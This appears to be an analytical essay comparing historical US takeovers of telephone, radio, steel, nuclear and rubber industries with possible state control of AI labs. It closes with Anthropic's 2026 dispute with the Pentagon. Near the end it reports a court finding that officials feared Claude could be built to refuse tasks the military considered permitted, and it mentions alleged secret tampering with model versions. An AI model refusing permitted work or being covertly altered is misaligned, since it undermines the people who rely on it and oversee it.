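Mackay accused Burleson of using wartime control to bring about permanent government ownership, according to WEHD's *Clarence Hungerford Mackay*. Burleson wanted competing companies to operate as one system. In November 1918, after the armistice, he also took control of the undersea cables, some of which belonged to Mackay's Commercial Cable Company.

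When Mackay refused to unify his cables with Western Union's, Burleson put Western Union's president, Newcomb Carlton, in charge of both. *Carlton Heads Cable Systems* reported that the order barred Mackay and two colleagues from any part in running them. In March 1919 Burleson removed Mackay from Postal Telegraph too, and he regained the post only after the government returned the company.

| | AT&T (Bell System) | Postal Telegraph |
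|---|---|---|
| Response to the takeover | Pledged full support | Opposed Burleson's policies |
| Earnings under government control | $53.3 million | $3.8 million |
| Compensation set | $66.4 million, by contract | $1.68 million, by Burleson's award |
| Financial outcome | Accepted $9.3 million from the government on top of its earnings | Refused to hand over $2.1 million, and the government sued |
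| Managers | Stayed and helped run the industry | President removed, then reinstated |

AT&T ended up with about $62.6 million, or 117 percent of what its system had earned under government control. It had claimed $13.4 million from the government but settled for $9.3 million to avoid a long dispute. Burleson awarded Postal only 44 percent of what its lines had earned.

These percentages probably exaggerate the penalty for resisting. Burleson generally tied compensation to what companies had earned on their capital before the takeover, much as Congress had done for the railroads. AT&T's costs had risen faster than its rates, so it earned less than the agreed amount and the government made up most of the difference. Postal earned more than its award, so Burleson demanded the excess. He also collected excess earnings from some companies that had signed contracts, but only about $96,000 in total.

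Burleson said that Postal's demands were excessive given the capital and revenue in its own sworn reports. Postal's secretary replied that courts had ruled that railroads were entitled to at least the profits they earned, and that Burleson wanted to cover Western Union's losses with Postal's money, according to *Declare Postal Telegraph Profits Sought to Make Good U. S. Losses*. The lawsuit was still pending in February 1921.

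Mackay fared better financially with his cables, although he lost in court. In *Commercial Cable Co. v. Same*, Hand (1919) rejected his companies' challenge on the merits. The Supreme Court then dismissed the appeal in *Commercial Cable Company v. Burleson* (1919) because the government had already returned the cables. The government had also returned all the cables' revenue. Burleson's officials had doubted that they had any legal claim to money the companies collected abroad.

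#### Telephone rates

AT&T also gained from higher rates. Burleson introduced an installation charge that the company had long wanted and raised long-distance rates by about 20 percent from January 1919. In March he approved local rate increases that added about 14 percent to the Bell System's local revenue, according to Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010). Janson and Yoo put the total value of the increases at roughly $50 million. Without Burleson, AT&T would have had to persuade regulators to approve the increases state by state.

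Authorities in ten states won injunctions against some of Burleson's rate increases. AT&T's lawyers prepared much of the government's defense, and in June 1919 the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal control had displaced the states' power to set local rates. Vail then intensified his campaign for the return of the lines. Congress returned them at the end of July and let Burleson's rates stand for up to four more months. The Federal Communications Commission's investigators concluded that the results were "fully gratifying" to AT&T.

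Inflation makes that conclusion look too strong. Purple Motes puts inflation at 17 percent a year, which would have raised consumer prices about 37 percent between mid-1917 and mid-1919. AT&T's rates rose by less than that, so the increases probably did more to limit its losses from inflation than to enrich it.

#### Whether cooperation made the difference

AT&T and Postal differed in more than their willingness to cooperate. Vail and Burleson both wanted a unified telephone system, so Vail gave up little by agreeing with him. Mackay's companies competed with a larger rival and had more to lose from unification. Burleson also needed AT&T's managers, because the Post Office had no experience running a telephone network.

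Western Union's treatment suggests that cooperating before the takeover mattered less than cooperating after it. Carlton had told the Senate that he saw no need for the takeover, yet five months later Burleson gave him control of a competitor's cables. Vail had campaigned against government ownership for years. Burleson treated both men well because they worked with him once he was in charge. If a lab could do the same, it would have less reason to cooperate years in advance.

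Even AT&T could not be sure its good standing would last. In February 1919 one of its executives, H. B. Thayer, passed on gossip from Washington that officials had begun to realise they had botched the takeover and might turn on everyone connected with the compensation contract. Thayer worried about what would happen if they got "nasty" and the contract did not cover an extension of government control. He faced the commitment problem that the bargaining argument has to overcome, even though AT&T had a signed contract and many of its executives were working for the government.

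Mackay kept his business despite his resistance, though he temporarily lost control of it and faced a lawsuit over the equivalent of more than half a year's earnings from his land lines. In 1921, according to WEHD, his companies operated about 330,000 miles of wire and 20,000 miles of cable.

### Radio, 1917 to 1919

Radio changed hands more permanently. The Navy used a 1912 law to take control of the industry in April 1917, on the day the United States entered World War I. It added more than 50 commercial stations to its network and closed the rest, along with every amateur station.

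Different companies owned the patents on different parts of the best radio equipment, so none could build it without risking a lawsuit. The Navy agreed to protect its suppliers from patent claims, which let them combine the technologies. It also bought radio companies, partly to bring their patents together.

Ten days after the armistice, the Navy's allies in Congress introduced a bill to make its control of radio permanent. Wilson supported the bill, but the Navy had alienated the large companies and the amateurs, and other departments wanted radio for themselves. Committee members were particularly angry that the Navy had bought companies. They shelved the bill, and Congress prohibited further purchases.

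The Navy still kept the industry from going back to its previous owners, because it believed that British interests controlled American Marconi, one of the main companies. It approached Owen Young, General Electric's general counsel, about forming an American company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). American Marconi transferred all its assets to RCA in exchange for RCA stock. RCA's charter limited foreigners to 20 percent of its shares and allowed only American citizens to be officers or directors. RCA, General Electric and AT&T then licensed their patents to one another, which created what Janson and Yoo call a government-sanctioned monopoly.

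American Marconi's shareholders kept a stake in a promising business, so the outcome was much milder than expropriation. But the company lost its independence even though Congress had rejected government ownership. Lab leaders could conclude that blocking nationalization in Congress may not be enough if the security services object to a company's owners. The case also counts against Nick Bostrom's suggestion that AGI companies might seek protection from influential foreign investors, because the Navy intervened over foreign ownership.

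### Steel, 1952

Steel companies stopped a takeover in court, which Mackay could not do. The government had seized factories during labour disputes before. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) recounts that President Franklin Roosevelt took over meat-packing and petroleum plants during the Second World War, often because of such disputes.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike over pay, so President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Company presidents stayed on to manage the mills for the government, but the companies sued immediately.

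On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to seize the mills had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants to settle labour disputes. The government returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for about seven weeks.

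Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and his separate opinion has become the more influential one. He distinguished three situations:

1. **Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is then at its greatest.
2. **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the answer may depend on events more than on abstract legal theory.
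3. **The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress.** Presidential power is at its lowest, and the president can rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot override.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. The railroad, telephone and radio takeovers belong in the first, because a statute authorized each. This difference helps explain why the steel companies won and Mackay lost.

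A president who wanted to seize a frontier lab today would be in a weaker legal position than Wilson was, because the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapsed in 1953. A court might treat the lapse as a refusal by Congress, which would put a seizure in Jackson's third category, or as silence by Congress, which would put it in the second. Priority orders would fall in the first category because the Act still authorizes them.

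*Youngstown* gives a lab's leaders reason to think they could defeat an outright seizure in court. But Congress took only 19 days to authorize the telephone takeover in 1918. If officials convinced Congress that AGI was an emergency, Congress could pass a law authorizing the seizure even after a lab had won its case.

### How an AI lab would differ

Railroads and telephone companies owned fixed networks, which kept most of their value whoever ran them. Even so, Postmaster General Albert Burleson let AT&T's executives run much of the telephone system after the government took it over. A government that took over an AI lab would depend even more on its staff, who could leave. Officials could therefore pay the shareholders very little and still offer the researchers generous terms to stay.

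The railroad formula would be bad for the owners of a fast-growing lab. If a lab lost $4 billion, then lost $2 billion, then broke even in the three years before a takeover, its average operating income would be minus $2 billion. The formula would give its owners nothing, even if investors valued the company at hundreds of billions. If the lab then became profitable, the profits would go to the government. AT&T benefited from a guarantee based on past earnings because its costs were rising. A lab on the verge of large profits would be closer to Postal's position.

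A lab would also need more new capital than the telephone companies did. AT&T told Congress that each new telephone required an investment of about $150 and that it had installed 168,000 in the first quarter of 1919, which comes to about $25 million. Frontier AI combines rapid technological change with heavy investment, and Janson and Yoo conclude that governments have difficulty overseeing industries with both traits. Officials who accepted this conclusion might prefer to control how a lab's models are used and let private investors pay for the computers.

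Owners might also welcome the protection from liability that a wartime takeover could provide. In *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Poston* (1921), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Western Union was not liable for negligently delaying a message while the government controlled its lines. The government had not agreed to let people sue it for such harms either. If the same rule applied to a lab, state control would relieve its owners of responsibility for accidents and could leave the victims with nobody to sue.

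The wartime takeovers also had time limits. Railroad control could last at most 21 months after the war, and the telephone law was to expire when the country ratified a peace treaty. Congress wrote in the Federal Control Act that the law was emergency legislation and did not settle future policy on ownership. Burleson and the Navy wanted permanent control but could not get it once the emergency had passed. Customers resented the higher telephone rates, and the unions disliked having the government as an employer.

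There might be no equivalent moment for AGI. Rivalry with China would not end with a peace treaty, and officials who considered a model too dangerous for private hands would probably still think so a year later. An owner who expected state control to be permanent would have more reason than Vail did to seek good terms in advance, because they could not count on the government losing interest.

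## Companies that built technology the state owned

The companies that the government took over in 1918 had already built their networks, and they got them back within about two years. A government AGI project might instead have private companies build and run a new technology that the state owns or reserves. Leopold Aschenbrenner found the history of such arrangements reassuring because companies could eventually sell civilian versions of what they had built.

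### Plutonium for a dollar

In the autumn of 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, needed a company to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. He wanted the chemical maker DuPont, but its managers were reluctant. Critics had called the company a war profiteer for making gunpowder in the First World War. According to the Nuclear Museum, DuPont agreed only after a call from President Roosevelt, and then insisted that its fee be one dollar and that the government own all the patents. TIME's *How to Make a Buck* reports that the government also paid every cost of the $350 million plant at Hanford, Washington, including the salaries of DuPont's staff.

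When the operating contracts came up for renewal in 1946, DuPont was determined to leave, so Groves turned to General Electric (GE). The Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History* says the contract called for GE to build and run a government-owned laboratory at Knolls, five miles from its home plant in Schenectady, New York. GE could work on atomic power at the laboratory.

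DuPont took on the job when nobody knew whether it would work, asked for nothing, and left with nothing to sell. GE replaced it four years later and got a laboratory in a field it wanted to enter, because it was negotiating with a general who needed a replacement. Who had cooperated earlier had little effect on what each company got.

DuPont worked for the government again on a plant for the hydrogen bomb, again for a fee of one dollar. Its president, Crawford Greenewalt, said the company had not wanted the job. At the time, the government was also pursuing three antitrust suits to break up DuPont. An AI lab on good terms with the Pentagon could likewise get no special treatment from other parts of the government.

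DuPont accepted unprofitable government work, for a fee of one dollar, out of patriotism and concern for its reputation. Its motives also complicate the earlier suggestion that a lab accepting such work may be preparing for state control.

### The nuclear monopoly and its end

U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) seemed to make the state's ownership permanent. A new Atomic Energy Commission became the only lawful owner of any plant that could make enough fissionable material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) for a bomb. It also owned all such material, including any that private researchers might produce later. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a law that gave the state every model above a certain capability, including any that companies later trained with their own money.

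Contractors could run the commission's plants, but they had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract without permission. Congress banned new patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and revoked existing patents of that kind. Anyone who made such an invention had to report it to the commission, usually within 60 days. Companies that had learned through the bomb project where public land held uranium could not profit by staking claims there.

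The law gave the owners some protection by requiring just compensation for the patents and material the government took. It also allowed commercial licences, but only after the commission had reported on the social, political, economic and international effects of each new use and Congress had been in session for 90 days to consider the report.

Congress opened nuclear power to private industry in 1954. Walker and Wellock (2010) explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the Cold War had first led officials to restrict commercial use, but then led them to promote it because they feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian nuclear power. The new law let companies own reactors and gave them access to technical data, but the government still owned the fuel. Congress kept that rule until 1964, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

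Companies responded cautiously. In 1955 the commission offered to do research for them, subsidize some of their own research and waive fuel charges for seven years, but the companies had to pay for the plants. By August, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build a plant. Some Democrats in Congress thought this was too slow, and in 1956 they proposed a bill to have the government build six pilot plants itself, which was narrowly defeated.

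GE and Westinghouse were in the best position to supply the new market because both had learned to build reactors at public expense, Westinghouse largely through its work on the Navy's submarines. But this experience did not bring quick profits. GE had priced its Dresden plant in Illinois at $45 million, and before the plant was finished, TIME's *Atomic Power* reported costs about $20 million above that. TIME expected GE to have lost $80 million on its nuclear program by the time Dresden was complete.

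In 1963 GE began offering complete nuclear plants at a fixed price, and Westinghouse did the same. GE sold the first, at Oyster Creek in New Jersey, as a loss leader to put the company ahead if demand took off, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*. Energetics Incorporated's *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) finds that the strategy made both companies industry leaders but lost them significant sums on the 14 plants they sold this way.

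Demand for reactors did grow quickly, and by the end of 1974 American utilities had 233 in operation, under construction or on order. But by the early 1980s, according to *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty*, reactor makers had to plan for three to five years without a new order.

### Synthetic rubber

In January 1939 an executive of Standard Oil of New Jersey visited the Army and Navy Munitions Board to ask about its interest in rubber. Standard did not make or use rubber, but it held rights to synthetic rubber through a deal with the German chemical cartel I.G. Farben. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee, found that officials had no plan for what to do if the country lost its imports of natural rubber.

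Standard soon had its own plan for a new company. Standard would own 51 percent, tire makers could buy the rest, and the government might contribute a subsidy. The company would be ready if officials later decided that they needed a rubber industry quickly and at any cost. This comes closer to the expectation motive than anything DuPont or GE did, because Standard foresaw that the state might need the technology and tried to settle its ownership beforehand.

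During the war, the government paid for the plants and owned them, while oil, chemical and tire companies ran them for their costs plus a fixed fee. The companies still had a great deal of influence. Solo writes that officials lacked the expertise to judge competing processes, so they bargained over the price of what the companies proposed and did little planning themselves. A government that took over AI research could easily end up in the same position.

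The government and the companies compromised on patents. In December 1941, after pressure from the Justice Department, American owners pooled their patents in a federal agency, the Rubber Reserve Company. Standard gave up royalties on the main tire rubber, and the government seized I.G. Farben's rights. But Standard kept its patents on butyl, another type of rubber, and shared royalties on a key ingredient with three other companies.

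These terms gave companies little reason to innovate, because an operator earned the same fee whether or not it improved its process. Solo concludes that the technology stagnated. In 1943, the year officials expected to be critical, the plants made about 217,000 tons of rubber against a target of 596,000. Solo blames that shortfall mainly on poor planning and competition with aviation fuel production for materials. His verdict is harsher than most, but the 2025 working paper *Rubber Famine* also argues that historians have paid too little attention to the program's defects.

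The government tried to sell the plants in 1946 but found too few buyers for the most important ones. In a 1948 law, Congress declared that a free, competitive private industry would serve national security best. The Korean War then delayed the sale until 1955. By then the patent pools had ended under pressure from companies. Solo presumes these companies wanted a stronger position before the plants came up for sale.

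The operators had a large advantage when it came to bidding:

- Standard or its affiliates made the only bids for the butyl plants.
- All but one of the plants that made the finished tire rubber attracted a single bid, from the company or companies already running it.
- Eight plants that made butadiene, the key ingredient, drew bids from 15 companies, but previous operators won all except one.

Know-how explains part of this, and patents probably mattered too. The government had let operators install their own patented processes in its plants, so an outsider who bought a plant might owe royalties to the company that used to run it. Standard claimed 163 patents on butyl rubber alone. Solo had no proof that the companies had agreed not to bid against each other, but he could not rule it out.

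The Canadian government also built a synthetic-rubber plant during the war and paid private companies to run it. It found no private buyers after the war, so it set up a state-owned company, Polymer Corporation. Polymer gradually ended those contracts and by 1951 ran everything itself. It made a profit and paid dividends to the treasury. The US government also failed to find buyers for its main plants at first, but it kept its contractors, who were still running the plants when it tried again.

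### How AT&T lost its lead in satellites

AT&T had benefited from the government's takeover of the telephone system in 1918, but it fared much worse with satellites. In 1960 it asked regulators for permission to launch an experimental communications satellite, which it planned to follow quickly with a commercial system. Whalen writes in *Communications Satellites* that the request surprised the government, which had no policy on satellite communications. AT&T paid for its satellite, Telstar, and reimbursed NASA for launching it in July 1962. Meanwhile, NASA hired RCA and Hughes Aircraft to build competing designs.

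Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act that August. Some members wanted public ownership, while a group around Senator Robert Kerr, backed by AT&T and RCA, wanted private ownership. The compromise was Comsat, a company designed to operate as a private business while serving the public interest, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation*. Communications companies could own up to half of it. AT&T bought about 29 percent, the largest block, but no longer controlled the international system it had set out to build.

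Comsat then chose a satellite design from Hughes over a joint offer from AT&T and RCA, partly because of cost. AT&T and RCA had offered satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky, so continuous service would have taken dozens of them. The Hughes satellite circled the Earth once a day and so stayed above the same place. Comsat launched its first satellite in April 1965. AT&T did not return to satellites until 1976, in partnership with Comsat.

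In *The Origins of Satellite Communications, 1945-1965*, Whalen blames government intervention for marginalizing AT&T. He argues that AT&T and Hughes had developed most of the technology privately, and that politicians stepped in to show that the United States was competing in space. That explains why AT&T lost control of the business, but AT&T's design also had drawbacks. The satellite expert Joseph Pelton told SpaceNews that AT&T was not overly concerned about costs because it would have passed them on to its customers. Hughes, which beat AT&T, had developed its design further under a NASA contract, but RCA also had a NASA contract and lost.

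### Britain's stake in Anglo-Persian Oil

In 1914 the British government took a majority stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP, and left its managers in charge. The Royal Navy was switching from coal to oil and wanted a secure supply. The company wanted money and had been courting officials. *Petroleum Politics and Persuasion* (Henry, 2021) examines how its chairman, Charles Greenway, won the support of the Foreign Office and the Admiralty.

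Under the May 1914 agreement, the government invested £2.2 million, nearly all of it in ordinary shares, as The Spectator (1914) reported. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company* puts the government's stake at 53 percent. The government could appoint two directors with a veto over everything the company did, but it promised to use the veto only on general policy and with due regard for the company's commercial interests. The company also got a long contract to supply the Admiralty at a confidential price.

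This was nationalization in the sense that the state owned most of the company, but its managers had more freedom than GE's did at Hanford. The Navy needed fuel and did not mind if the company also sold oil to others. A government that mainly wanted reliable access to a lab's models might accept a similar deal, or a minority stake like the one Washington has taken in Intel, but one that wanted to keep a dangerous capability from others would need much more control.

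The arrangement lasted, but according to the Business History Conference it caused friction after 1918, as the company's ambitions abroad clashed with official policy. The stake also gave the company a powerful ally. When Persia cancelled the company's concession in 1932, the British government had an interest in the dispute as both a shareholder and a customer.

### What the companies kept

| Company and start of the arrangement | Who owned the plants and patents | What the company received | Position about ten years later |
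|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, plutonium, 1942 | The government | Its costs and $1 | Building a hydrogen-bomb plant for another $1 |
| GE, plutonium, 1946 | The government, with patents on production banned | A contract that included the Knolls laboratory | Experienced in reactors and building Dresden at a loss |
| US rubber operators, 1942 | The government owned the plants, and companies pooled their patents | Costs, a fixed fee and some royalties | Still contractors, but three years from buying most of the plants |
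| AT&T, satellites, 1962 | AT&T owned Telstar, and Comsat ran the international business | No government funding | No satellite system of its own |
| Anglo-Persian, 1914 | The company, with the state as majority shareholder | £2.2 million and a naval contract | Still under its own managers |

Companies that worked for the state tended to gain skills that often helped them once the market opened. They were much less successful at keeping control of the technology while officials thought it vital. How much control they lost depended on what the government was worried about. It kept bomb material to itself because it feared that others would get it, but with rubber and oil it wanted a reliable supply and could leave more to the companies.

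These cases are a poor guide to how often the state owns a technology or how well the companies that build it do. They are well known because the technology succeeded, and GE and Westinghouse stand out because they went on to lead the industry. The table would not include a contractor that spent ten years on a failed government project, which makes partnership look more rewarding than it was. It also omits companies in fields such as computing, where the military paid for much early work but never claimed ownership of the technology, so state ownership looks more likely than it was.

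Early cooperation also explains less than the table might suggest. GE arrived later than DuPont and did better, while Standard approached officials nearly three years before Pearl Harbor but did not secure ownership of the plants. The rubber companies benefited most from running the plants when the government decided to sell. A lab leader who studied these cases would have reason to want the lab's researchers inside any government project, but little reason to court officials years in advance.

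### Boeing and nuclear power as precedents

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that civilian nuclear energy "flourished as private projects" in the 1960s and 1970s, until environmentalists shut it down. Utilities did order many reactors, but companies had waited eight years for Congress to open the field and 18 for the right to own the fuel. At a 10 percent annual discount rate, a dollar of profit due in eight years is worth 47 cents today, and one due in 18 years is worth 18 cents. He also omits the losses that GE and Westinghouse took to create the market.

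Waiting would hurt an AI lab even more, because its models go out of date quickly. If the state reserved frontier AI for eight years, the models a lab had handed over would be worthless by the time it could sell AI again. Its staff might still have valuable skills, as GE's engineers did, if they had worked on the state's project and not left for other jobs.

Boeing, whose 707 airliner grew out of its bombers, is a more comforting example but less relevant. Aschenbrenner pointed out that the company can sell civilian jets freely while selling stealth fighters only to the government. But the government never had a monopoly on aircraft, and Boeing had sold airliners before the war. Bombers and airliners are also different machines, so officials can restrict one without restricting the other. The same AI model may be able to write a bank's software and break into its network. A government could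 require safeguards on the commercial version, but if it did not trust them, it might keep the model off the market.

Aschenbrenner acknowledged part of this difference in a footnote. He noted that private companies help make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so the AGI project he had in mind would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. His forecast is therefore more favorable to the labs than the nuclear precedent he used.

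In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) use the same history to argue for public ownership, citing American successes in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. They propose that, if the two labs fail financially, the government turn their research operations into something like national laboratories and run their data centres like utilities. Investors would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn civil-service pay.

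The history supports only part of that plan. AT&T itself paid for Telstar. The government owned the buildings of the early national laboratories, but it left the hiring and much of the daily management to outside institutions that scientists already wanted to work for, such as the University of Chicago at Argonne and GE at Knolls.

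## How Washington treated cooperative and resistant labs in 2026

In the historical cases, companies gained little from courting officials years in advance and more from being useful when the government wanted something. In early 2026 the Trump administration wanted the AI labs to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose. OpenAI agreed and Anthropic refused. Because Anthropic had cooperated early, its treatment shows how much early cooperation helped a lab that later refused a government demand.

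### Anthropic's two exceptions

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its ordinary one and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a banned use.

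In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

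Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions, although it was uncertain whether Title I of the Act allowed this.

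The two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to buy from and the second that the government could not do without Claude. Lin later counted this contradiction against the government. But both threats served the same bargaining purpose, because each made refusing worse for Anthropic.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, before the deadline passed, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and ordered every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The Pentagon itself would keep using Claude for up to six months.

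Less than eight months earlier, the same administration had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic lost its good standing while that administration was still in office, whereas the bargaining argument's main weakness was that a later government might ignore a lab's record.

However, officials remembered the earlier help and had asked for more. The invented example in the bargaining argument treated the burden of cooperating as single and fixed, but a lab that starts cooperating early cannot know what officials will ask for next. Anthropic decided that keeping the last two restrictions mattered more than its standing with the Pentagon.

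### OpenAI's agreement of 27 February

Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified military work. Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. He added that the Pentagon already agreed with both principles and reflected them in law and policy.

OpenAI's limits sound close to what Anthropic had asked for. But Hegseth's order on lawful uses covered every AI contract, so they may add little to what the law already required. The important difference was probably who would decide. Hegseth objected to a supplier having a "veto" over the military. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Lin read this as an offer of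 flexibility, but a commander could reasonably hear it as a requirement to ask permission in the middle of an operation.

Altman said he had wanted to calm the dispute, and he asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab. He denied that the government had threatened OpenAI, which may well be true. But even without a direct threat, OpenAI could already see from Hegseth's public ultimatum to Anthropic what might happen if it refused.

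In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater" and said that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and not supporting Trump. He was writing about a competitor on the day it took over work Anthropic was losing, so his description of the contract should be read with some caution. But the timing supports Jade Leung's point that a lab's refusal achieves little if another lab will agree.

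OpenAI's decision to sign is weak evidence of what its leaders expected in 2023 or 2024. By February 2026, the pressure was visible and a rival had just lost its place, so any supplier had reason to sign.

### Two lawsuits and two answers

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and on 9 March the company challenged his designations under them in separate courts. A 2010 law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law in California, along with the wider bans. It challenged the designation under the other, a 2018 law on federal purchasing, in the federal appeals court in Washington.

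| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 2010 supply-chain law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Latest position | Still in force in late September | Request for a rehearing still pending on 20 November |

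Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She was unimpressed by the Pentagon's evidence, which rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. When it became clear that the company could not access a model once the military had installed it, the government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with the next version.

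One of Michael's emails made the fear of sabotage harder to believe. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. An official who feared sabotage would have been unlikely to try to buy more of the product.

Anthropic lost one claim. It relied on the Supreme Court's 1952 steel-seizure decision to argue that the president had no legal authority to order every agency to drop its products, but Lin found that it had not shown this. The 1952 decision protects companies well against a president who seizes their property, but it may protect them much less when the government stops buying from them.

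The Washington court took the Pentagon's fears more seriously. In its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal to give way. The judges weighed the "relatively contained" risk of financial harm to one company against the danger of interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

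In September two of the three appeals court judges ruled that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered permitted (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). They also rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

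The two courts therefore disagree about why the government acted, and labs would learn different lessons from each explanation. If Lin is right, Anthropic might still have lost the contract but avoided the wider punishment if it had refused quietly. If the Washington court is right, even a quiet refusal would have been enough to justify excluding the company from military work.

A third possibility is that nothing Anthropic could have done by late February would have helped, but Hegseth's ultimatum plainly offered acceptance as a way out. The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said. Lin read this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped by accepting the terms on 27 February. But the lawyers were defending a decision officials had already made, so the ultimatum is better evidence of what Hegseth wanted at the time.

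Both rulings could still be overturned. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling. Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the other case. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the September ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

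### What refusing cost, and what gave Anthropic leverage

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had asked about the dispute, many of them afraid of being associated with the company. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

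The courts prevented much of this damage. The government noted that Anthropic's valuation had risen, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California attributed the company's continued health to the March injunction. The lost revenue was Anthropic's own forecast, made while it was asking a judge for relief.

No court restored Anthropic's military business. In the March injunction, Lin (2026) left the Pentagon free to use other suppliers, and the September ruling let it keep barring Claude from defense work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked migration to other companies' models. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by September and expected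 to finish by the end of the month.

The Pentagon replaced most of Anthropic's systems in about six months, so two years of cooperation had not protected the company by making it hard to replace.

Officials elsewhere in the government soon wanted to work with Anthropic again. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, the company announced a project to use its new model, Mythos, to find and fix weaknesses in important software. It had already briefed officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials. According to press reports that Anthropic filed in court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos.

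This supports jhallard's argument that a lab's bargaining power comes largely from its next model. Officials who had publicly called Anthropic a threat had reason to deal with it once it had a model they needed. The model seems to have mattered more than Anthropic's earlier relationships, though those may have helped it arrange the briefings.

Anthropic also committed substantial resources to the security project without charging national-security customers. If the bargaining argument is right, labs worried about state control will do unpaid work of this kind. But by then Anthropic was in a legal fight with the government and had an obvious reason to show its value, so the work is weak evidence of its motives before 2026.

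### Early access and the Fable 5 restriction

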